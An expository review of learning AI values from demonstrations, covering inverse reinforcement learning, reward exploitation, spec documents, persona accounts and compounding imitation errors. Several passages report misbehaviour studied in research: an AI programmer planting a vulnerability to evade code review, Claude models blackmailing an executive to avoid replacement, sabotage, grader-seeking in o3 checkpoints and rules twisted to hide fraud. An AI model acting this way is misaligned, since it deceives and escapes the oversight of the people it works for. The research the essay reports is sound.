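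Some absurd accounts fit everything she does. In one, she is a perfect planner whose only reward comes from doing exactly what she did. In another, she is a perfectly bad planner who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. In a third, she has no values, and her planner ignores rewards and outputs her behaviour. Each of these is only slightly longer than a description of her behaviour. No account that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than that, because anyone who has the reward and the planner can run the planner on the reward and recover the behaviour. The absurd accounts are therefore about as simple as an account can be, while the true one is probably longer because it also contains information about which of her habits are mistakes.

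Their argument allows for learning values, but only with some assumption about how people err that comes from outside the behaviour, for instance from psychology or from asking people. Ordinary knowledge of people is enough to exclude the absurd accounts, but it may not settle the case of the £3 receipt.

If the engineers attribute every habit to the bookkeeper's values, the system reproduces her mistakes and performs about as well as a clone. If they mistake one of her values for a planning error, the system "corrects" it and stops looking for receipts. IRL can outperform the bookkeeper only if it treats some of her behaviour as mistaken, so engineers who want that have to risk the second error, which is more dangerous.

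Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when the assumed relationship between reward and behaviour is wrong. Some errors are harmless. If engineers misjudge how consistently the demonstrator picks better paths, the inferred weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, so the ranking of paths stays the same. Misjudging how much she discounts the future is more serious. If she skips a tedious check because its benefit is a year away, an observer who assumes she weighs all times equally will infer that she does not care about the benefit. In their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that even mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This mathematical result does not show how often such large errors occur with real people.

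### What an optimiser does with a wrong reward

The left-wall reward can produce bad behaviour even without a cupboard. Each tile along the wall adds 0.74 and each step subtracts 0.5, so every step along the wall gains 0.24. The engineers fitted the reward to three sensible routes, and the left one scores highest of the three. A planner free to choose any path would earn more by walking up and down beside the wall and never reaching the door.

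Optimisation tends to select for errors like this one. Suppose a learned reward is right on average, but its score for each option has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good options, that option's score is too high by about 1.5 on average. With a thousand options, the overestimate is about 3.2. As the search widens, the winning score depends more on error. Real errors are worse than random ones because they can be systematic, and an optimiser that finds a systematic error can exploit it repeatedly.

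In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes three ways such errors arise in rewards learned from people. First, the feedback may be wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a booking and approves. Second, a harmful feature may be absent from the training data, so the reward model never learns to penalise it. Third, some features are good only in small amounts. A few emojis make an answer friendlier and a little persuasion can help a student, but a reward model that has only seen small amounts may treat more as better.

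Dragan's more worrying example is an AI programmer. Reviewers reward it when the company deploys its code, so the reward model learns to score deployed code highly, whether or not the code does what people want. While people check every change, the best way to get code deployed is to write code that looks good. Later the company gives the programmer more permissions and less supervision, and the best strategy under the same learned reward is now to plant a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The flaw in the reward was minor in training but matters a great deal in the new situation.

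Critics often object that a system clever enough to plan this would also understand that nobody wants it. Dragan agrees that it probably would, but argues that training sets the learned reward as the target, and nobody yet has a reliable way to extract the model's knowledge of what people want and make that the target instead. The knowledge could make things worse, since a system that knows people would object has a reason to hide what it is doing.

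The danger requires both a wrong reward and a system that can pursue it competently in new situations. In 2024 Dragan thought systems were not yet competent enough to cause serious harm this way, but that becomes less reassuring as agents improve. The competence that makes an inferred reward useful in new situations also makes an error in it dangerous.

She suggests considering several possible rewards instead of settling on one. A robot unsure whether its owner avoids carpets or likes the left wall could notice that the two imply different choices about the short cut, and ask. This helps when the data are ambiguous, but not when the feedback is consistently biased, because the system then becomes confident of the wrong answer.

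### Testing rewards in changed environments

Adversarial IRL produced the best-known early tests of transfer. In this family of methods, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminator and the learner train in turn until the discriminator can no longer tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

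Fu, Luo and Levine argued in 2018 that a reward learned this way often fails to transfer because of shaping. If the reward depends on actions, training can add shaping terms to it that reflect the layout of the training environment. These terms cancel out in that environment but may not in another. Fu and colleagues' version of the method puts the shaping terms in a separate component and makes the remaining reward depend only on the state.

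They tested it in simulation by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In one test, a simple agent had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved a wall. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk after they disabled two of its legs. The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward in the maze. On the damaged robot, it fell well short of the true reward but still produced walking. Rewards that also depended on actions did poorly, as did policies carried over directly from the first environment.

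These results support Ng and Russell's claim about as directly as any experiment has. However, the experiments tested only whether a task objective transfers. The objectives were "reach this point" and "move forward", and neither test included anything like a carpet to avoid.

### Reading a reward off a cloned policy

Xu and colleagues propose using behaviour cloning to give IRL a starting reward as well as a starting policy. Adversarial methods need many attempts in the environment, and cloning the demonstrator first saves surprisingly few of them, because the learner's performance tends to drop again early in adversarial training. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward, which starts out random and so misdirects the cloned policy.

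They assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, much as in maximum-entropy IRL. Let *V*(*s*) be the value she can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the value if she first takes action *a*. Under this assumption the log of her probability of taking *a* is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Since *Q* is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state,

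$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

This is the shaping formula with *V* as the potential and no discounting, so her log-probabilities are a shaped version of her true reward. A learner in the same environment needs only a shaped version. A clone estimates her probabilities, so its log-probabilities can serve as the starting reward.

A clone's errors can compound over a long task and take it off course, but it may still score single steps well enough to guide another learner. Xu and colleagues argue that compounding error arises when the clone acts. A reward computed from the clone's predictions scores one state and action at a time, and those predictions remain accurate near the situations that the demonstrator visited.

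Their bound on the error in the starting reward supports this, with a condition. Up to logarithmic factors, its contribution to the gap between learner and demonstrator is at most proportional to

$$\frac{C\,|S|\,|A|\,T^2}{K N}$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, horizon *T*, *K* rounds of adversarial training and *N* demonstrations. The factor *C* is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the clone visits a state and how often the demonstrator does. If the clone wanders into states that she hardly ever reaches, *C* becomes enormous and the bound says little. Compounding error therefore still matters to the guarantee, even though it does not affect the individual scores. In practice, the later adversarial training can correct the reward in such states.

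On eight simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a one-legged robot hop, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods. On four of them it came close to expert performance with far fewer attempts. Cloning the policy without also initialising the reward gave little improvement over no pretraining. Xu and colleagues report learning curves from three runs per method, so the gain is hard to quantify precisely.

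All of this measures task skill in an unchanged environment. The carpet room shows why the reward might not transfer. Suppose the clone, at the gap by the left wall, gives "forward" a probability of 0.98 and "turn back" a probability of 0.01. Going forward then scores −0.02 and turning back scores −4.6. With the cupboard in the way, the robot could push against it for more than 200 steps and still score better than if it turned back once. The score for going forward includes the value of the tile beyond the gap, which the robot can no longer reach. Fu, Luo and Levine made their reward depend only on states to avoid this kind of problem.

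### Explicit and implicit rewards in language models

Language models raise the same question about whether to read a reward off the policy or learn it separately. In the usual approach, engineers add a small output layer to a language model and train it to score responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an explicit reward model. Any language model also defines an implicit one, which scores a response by how much more probable it has become since the start of training:

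$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π₀ the model before training and β a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains a model through this implicit reward.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same pairs of better and worse responses, starting from the same language models, and measured how often each ranked new pairs correctly. In a small controlled test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the better responses always expressed agreement. Both kinds learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

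They explain this by how one training step changes the scores of other responses. In an explicit model, a new response's score rises if its internal representation is more like that of the better example than that of the worse one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the score of a paraphrase of the better example rises too. Training an implicit model raises the probability of the particular words in the better example, which leaves less probability for the different words in a paraphrase. The paraphrase's score can therefore fall while the original's rises.

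They also tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model could not produce any such route, but it recognised 99.3% of them, slightly more than the explicit model.

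A larger experiment used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
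| Mathematics | Different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models handled new wording better than implicit ones, but not new subjects. Implicit models trained on chat were ten percentage points better than explicit ones at judging mathematics and code, and training on mathematics did little to help either kind judge chat. A separate reward model therefore does not transfer better in general.

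The experiment measured ranking accuracy, and the models learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations. The rewording tests do measure whether a learned preference holds when the wording changes, which any transfer of values would require. The mathematics and code tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which is closer to task skill than to values.

### A reward from demonstrations for a language model

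Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, infer a language model's reward from demonstrations, without human comparisons. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five measures of topic, and length. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses using only these numbers, and the reward is the log of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. As the model improves, the engineers refit the classifier on its latest responses, as in adversarial IRL. Because the features have names, engineers can inspect what the reward favours.

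The reward is based on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model as well as on the demonstrations, so it includes outside judgement about what makes a good answer. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and for children.

The main experiment trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 4,000 demonstrations. A language-model judge compared each trained version with the original model on new prompts. The win rates below exclude ties.

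| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% |
| SFT, then training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

Copying the demonstrations with SFT beat using PARED's inferred reward alone, but combining the two beat either one. This means the demonstrations, together with the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, held useful information that SFT had not extracted. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat SFT alone, 64.6% to 57.9%, which fits the idea that a reward is a more compact thing to learn. The comparison with direct training on the scores suggests that it helps to learn how the demonstrations balance the features, rather than simply maximise helpfulness and harmlessness. That result did not hold on another model, Gemma 3-4B, where direct training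 after SFT reached 75.9% and PARED 61.8%.

The experiment also clearly shows an optimiser exploiting a learned reward. The demonstrations tended to be longer than the original model's answers, so the classifier gave length a positive weight. Wiliński and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model against the fixed classifier. Average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, far above the demonstrations' average of 532. By the end, the classifier scored the model's responses above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons, but the model's win rate had fallen to 58.1%, from 79.0% after SFT. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model applied throughout but did not prevent the exploitation.

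Refitting the classifier during training kept responses near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% result. Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The win rate after SFT was 83.7% with a fixed classifier and 84.6% with refitting. Refitting works because the demonstrations show how long a good answer is, and engineers could remove length because they could see its weight. Neither remedy would reveal a flaw that the eight features do not measure, or one that appears only in situations without demonstrations.

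The win rates measure how well responses match one judge's preferences on familiar kinds of prompts, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. They also report improvements on a second set of prompts, after collecting new demonstrations and fitting a new reward for it. The method therefore worked on more than one dataset, but they did not test whether a single inferred reward could guide a model in kinds of situations missing from its demonstrations.

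## The case for teaching the reasons along with the behaviour

The recordings show that the bookkeeper refused but not why, so behaviour cloning and reward inference both rely on a guess about her reasons. Some researchers therefore still use imitation but add text explaining the purpose of the demonstrated behaviour, to guide the model when it encounters the founder's spreadsheet.

### What a finite set of examples leaves open

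Machine-learning systems can give the right output for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. A network built to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

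When the demonstrations fit two motives equally well, something else has to decide between them, and a little probability shows what it is. Let *h* be a concern for true accounts and *k* a habit of refusing openly dishonest requests. After a learner sees demonstrations *D*, the odds between the two motives are

$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(k \mid D)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(k)} \times \prod_{i} \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, h)}{P(a_i \mid s_i, k)}$$

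If both motives give every recorded action the same probability, each factor in the product is 1, and ten thousand recordings leave the odds unchanged. The assistant's behaviour in a new case then depends on the first ratio, which is how plausible one motive was relative to the other before training. Neural networks learn some patterns more readily than others, and these tendencies play the same role as that ratio, although the networks don't keep a list of motives and update it by this formula.

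Developers can add demonstrations in which the intended motive and the wrong ones lead to different acts, or they can make the intended motive the likelier explanation before the model sees any demonstrations. Adding demonstrations works only against wrong motives that somebody has thought of, and a principle as complex as honesty has many close variants. Li and colleagues take the second approach, using documents about a model spec that are meant to favour the intended motive from the start.

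### The cheese-preference experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a deliberately trivial subject, using chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value things that are cheap and easy to find, might like things associated with American culture, or might just prefer the taste of those cheeses.

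The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on each set. They used the base version, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

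The tests covered topics other than cheese. Those for affordability involved choices between items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while those for American culture involved political opinions on economic and cultural matters. On average over four training seeds, each model moved towards the value in its own spec. Control models trained on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese transcripts, generalised less well, so the transcripts contributed to the generalisation even though they mention neither art nor politics.

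Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and added a stricter test. Documents in praise of American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate this spillover from an effect on how the model interprets the demonstrations, they calculated

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where *T* is the rate of answers that fit the value. Suppose a model gives affordable answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese transcripts alone and 60% with documents alone. If the two worked separately, together they would produce 65%. If the model in fact reaches 80%, *I* is the extra 15 points. The table gives *I* for each model, with 95% confidence intervals.

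| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

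Seven of the twelve intervals exclude zero, one of them barely. Gemma and Granite show the effect for both values, and Qwen shows it for neither. On OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese transcripts than with them. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They used one seed per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so part of the inconsistency may be noise. Documents can evidently change what a model learns from identical demonstrations, but the size of the change varies with the model and the value.

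Their own experiment with the fictional trading charter produced a much larger effect. The model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the charter's rules on skill and fair turns or by the lowest price. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which both approaches pick the same crew, a model trained on charter documents followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two conflict. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model's rate fell to 13% and the profit model's to 46%.

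The formula makes this collapse less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so they contribute factors of 1. Every example that could distinguish the motives counted against the documents. The result is still a problem for developers, because a large training set will contain some careless labels, like those of the manager who discarded the month with the missing receipt. Nobody can guarantee that enough good examples will outweigh them on every question of motive.

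### Falling back on stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues offer one explanation of why documents would influence a model's conduct. It came from their investigation into why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment tests. They considered whether the behavioural training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, whether training in other skills had generalised badly, or whether the safety training had left a gap that the model filled from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training at the time consisted of chat without tools. They suggest that when the model is given an agent's inbox full of secrets and threats, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the kind of AI that such stories usually contain.

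In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the character named Claude, although the model still misbehaved quite often under that name. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful conduct in these tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

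Kutasov and colleagues add that behaviour improved during later reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But the tasks in that training were aimed at harmlessness, so we can infer little from it about what other kinds of training might have done.

A negative result from OpenAI makes this question more pressing. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AIs choosing the aligned action, and then on reasoning in mathematics and code. It chose aligned answers more often than a model trained without the documents on multiple-choice questions similar to them. The two models did about equally well in tests of whether agents secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

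OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model never saw demonstrations that could have built on them. After the documents, OpenAI also trained its model with rewards for correct answers, whereas Anthropic rewarded harmless ones. Both results fit the idea that a disposition learned from stories fades during long, unrelated training unless something reinforces it, but neither team tested this directly.

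### Demonstrations as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general explanation. To predict text well, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds think and behave. Later training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose lines it writes in conversations with users. Each training example is evidence about this character. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt, including in ways the example doesn't show.

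Suppose a company wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to reply that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it can't discuss them. Either reply keeps the secret, but the first is a lie. If the character account is right, training on the lie makes the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

Several findings are consistent with the case for teaching reasons along with behaviour. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer would. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no demonstrations of this. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a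 direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much the model behaves like the Assistant. The same direction exists before any assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters.

In the odds formula, the competing hypotheses are now characters. Documents change which characters are plausible and may add new ones. Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. If pretraining supplies no character with the traits developers want, demonstrations can only select the nearest match. Marks and colleagues see Claude's constitution partly as a description of a new kind of character, which later training draws out.

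They are unsure how complete this account is. In one of their hypothetical cases, developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user is misled either way, but in the second case no character has lied, so studying the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the problem. More reinforcement learning might also produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. Game-playing systems have learned such behaviour without any human text.

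### Why use documents rather than questions and answers

Developers could teach the same content through conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by rewriting their documents as chats. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats and invented fewer details about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

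Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that a text's format affects what a model treats it as evidence of. During pretraining, a model acquires most of its knowledge from articles and books, so it readily learns new facts from similar texts. Chat data mostly teaches it how the assistant behaves. A conversation in which the assistant describes its values might therefore teach the model either that the description is true or that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. They say they don't fully understand the difference. Documents also have a practical advantage, since a narrator can describe a character's doubts and motives at length, which would be odd in a reply to a user.

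Documents often contain demonstrations too, so their effect may not come from explanation. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. On those two clauses, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose correctly 53% of the time, against 19% for a version not trained on documents about the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank on both models. This weakens the hope that explanation can teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

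### Reciting values and acting on them

To check whether their models were only reciting the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitutional documents. When the only later training was on a small set of ordinary chat, models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often.

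They also found that the models gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, and adding high-quality demonstrations did not close it. On the character account, the model has learned who Claude is but has not fully adopted that character.

Under less favourable training, a model's choices can diverge from the values it endorses, as with the model that kept endorsing the trading charter while mostly choosing profit. In a related test, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, on tasks where charter and profit agreed. The charter-trained model often reasoned with the charter's concepts, sometimes quoting it, but still chose the cheapest crew.

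Defenders of the approach can reply that they never proposed replacing good demonstrations with documents. Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations together cut agentic misalignment far more than either did alone. But if documents work only when the rest of the training is consistent with them, they cannot be relied on to correct a mistake in that training, which was part of the approach's original promise.

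### Rules or explanations

Teaching a model to reason about its values also gives it material for excuses. Li and colleagues use the term *policy misuse* for cases in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. For example, an assistant with a rule to protect the company's confidential information might cite it as grounds for hiding a fraud from the auditors. A model can also use a goal in its instructions to justify harm. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model reasons that its job is to serve American interests and that its replacement would end this service. It concludes that it should use an executive's affair against him, though it notes that this could count as blackmail.

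One response is to write more detailed rules. These cover more situations and leave less to interpretation, and an engineer can check whether the assistant obeyed them, whereas broad values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation. The other response is to explain the rules. No list of rules covers every case, but an assistant that knows why the bookkeeper never alters a posted figure can work out what to do about a deleted line. Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution to these two views, with the constitution relying more on judgement.

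Explaining a rule can make it harder to misuse, because a twisted reading usually defeats the rule's purpose, and a model that has learned the purpose has grounds to reject that reading. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding explanations and adding subrules both reduced policy misuse, with explanations reducing it more. But a model can also use a reason to justify an exception. If the assistant learns that posted figures matter because lenders rely on them, it may decide that no lender will look at a particular figure and that accuracy doesn't matter there. A flat prohibition leaves less room for such reasoning. A spec can keep firm rules and also explain them, as the explained version in Li and colleagues' tests did.

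### Rewarding good conduct without a text

A rival view is that a model can acquire good traits by practising them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction when the user applies pressure or the incentives conflict. They mixed a small number of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning at OpenAI, without first training the model on documents about the traits. The model improved on most of the alignment tests, including many unlike the training conversations.

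The researchers still had to decide which traits to reward, so their method depends on a view about values as much as a constitution does. But the model learns from the consequences of its answers and doesn't need to be trained on a written explanation of that view. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench a beneficial persona, so they could accept much of the character account and dispute only the need for documents.

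But rewards, like demonstrations, don't determine which motive a model learns. An assistant that cares about honesty and one that wants a high score will both answer honestly while a grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues devised a way to tell such motives apart. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents stating that graders reward one coding style while the developer prefers another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model writes code to please the grader, the two copies will favour opposite styles.

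They applied this to successive checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The model sided increasingly with the grader as the run went on. In a further test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Whether the documents stated that graders reward honesty or finished work affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's.

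That run did not include training in beneficial traits, so the result doesn't show that Jagadeesh and colleagues' model has the same fault. Their model also resisted prompts and further training designed to make it harmful. This is some evidence of a stable disposition, although a model that had learned to expect rewards for honesty might resist in the same way. Anthropic's practice doesn't settle the question either, because the company trains Claude on documents, demonstrations and rewards together. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a news report on the OpenAI work, noted that nobody had yet compared the two companies' approaches directly.

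## How imitation errors grow with the length of a task

However a model is trained, it will sometimes choose the wrong action, and in a long task it must then continue from the situation that action created. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can reduce the performance of a model trained by imitation.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose the assistant departs from the bookkeeper's choice in a fraction ε of the situations she reaches, and loses one point for each step it spends off track. Until its first mistake, it meets only situations that she could have met, so its chance of making any mistake in *T* steps is at most ε*T*. If it makes a mistake, it loses at most *T* points, even if it never gets back on track. The expected loss is therefore at most ε*T* × *T*, or ε*T*².

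The exact cost is easy to find if the assistant errs with the same probability ε at every step and never recovers. The chance that it is off track at step *t* is then 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*, and adding this up over the task gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t}\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds while ε*T* is small. The table compares this with an assistant that has a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step. Both err once in 1,000 steps when on track.

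| Steps in the task | Steps off track, no recovery | Steps off track, 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5.0 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of a short task nearly quadruples the expected number of steps spent off track. With recovery, each mistake leads to about five steps off track, however long the task is, so the expected total grows in proportion to the task's length. The two assistants would get the same score on the recordings, because the bookkeeper never went off track and so the recordings can't be used to test recovery.

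Ross and Bagnell's bound cannot be improved in general. Foster and colleagues note that even in an environment with three states, a learner with error rate ε can lose an amount of the order of ε*T*². But this does not show that behaviour cloning will do so badly. In the same environment, a clone would match the demonstrator perfectly after seeing one demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The bound limits the loss at a given error rate, but does not determine what error rate a given amount of data will produce.

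### Letting the demonstrator correct the learner

The recordings lack examples of recovery, and an obvious remedy is to collect some. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For the bookkeeping assistant, it would work like this:

1. The engineers train a first policy on the bookkeeper's recordings.
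2. They let the policy do the work and save every situation it reaches. In early rounds the bookkeeper may take some of the actions herself, which keeps a poor policy from wandering too far.
3. The bookkeeper goes through the saved situations and marks what she would have done in each.
4. The engineers add her answers to all the data from earlier rounds and train a new policy on the whole collection.
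5. They repeat the last three steps for several rounds, and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

If the assistant posts an invoice to the wrong account, the next round of data includes how the bookkeeper would correct it. The old data matters too, because a policy trained only on the latest round could forget how to handle earlier situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that engineers can avoid retraining from scratch by using any "no-regret" learning method, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can meet this condition.

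DAgger changes where the engineers measure the error rate. Let ε′ be the rate at which the assistant departs from the bookkeeper's choice in the situations that the assistant itself reaches. Over *T* steps it makes about ε′*T* mistakes. To find the total loss, charge each mistake with what it would cost if the bookkeeper took over straight afterwards. These charges add up exactly to the difference between her expected score and the assistant's. If no action costs more than μ in this sense, then

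$$\text{loss} \le \mu\,\varepsilon' T$$

This μ is the recoverability parameter. For a misposted invoice, μ might be 2, because the bookkeeper would need two steps to reverse it. With ε′ at 0.001, the assistant then loses at most 0.2 points in 100 steps and 0.4 in 200, so the bound grows linearly. A payment to a fraudster may be impossible even for the bookkeeper to reverse, in which case the bookkeeper's corrections cannot teach the assistant to undo it. Such a payment could ruin the rest of the task, making μ close to *T* and the bound quadratic again.

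Because μ is the cost of the worst action in any situation, one irreversible option is enough to make it large. The bound is therefore pessimistic for an assistant that makes only small mistakes. The bound also gives engineers a reason to require approval for irreversible actions, since removing these from the assistant's control lowers μ without further training.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human correcting the steering, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with corrections from a near-optimal planning program. DAgger beat earlier methods in both games. It requires someone to label possibly thousands of situations, although a stronger model could do this for a language-model agent.

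### How much data a learner needs

With more demonstrations ε should fall, but perhaps not fast enough to prevent quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this in tabular environments, where the learner keeps a separate entry for each state and learns nothing about one state from another. They proved that for any learner there is an environment in which its expected loss is at least of the order of

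$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and *N* is the number of demonstrations. The result holds even if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and even if the learner can act for *N* rounds and ask the demonstrator what to do in every state it visits. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

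*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains the growth in errors roughly as follows. At each step, the learner has a chance of about |*S*|/*N* of meeting a state missing from its data, where |*S*| is the number of states and *N* is the number of demonstrations. It then has to guess, and in the hard environments a wrong guess ruins the rest of the task. With 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations, that chance is about 0.002 per step. The probability that the learner has gone wrong by step *t* is then about 0.002*t*, so on average it loses about 10 steps of a 100-step task and 40 steps of a 200-step task.

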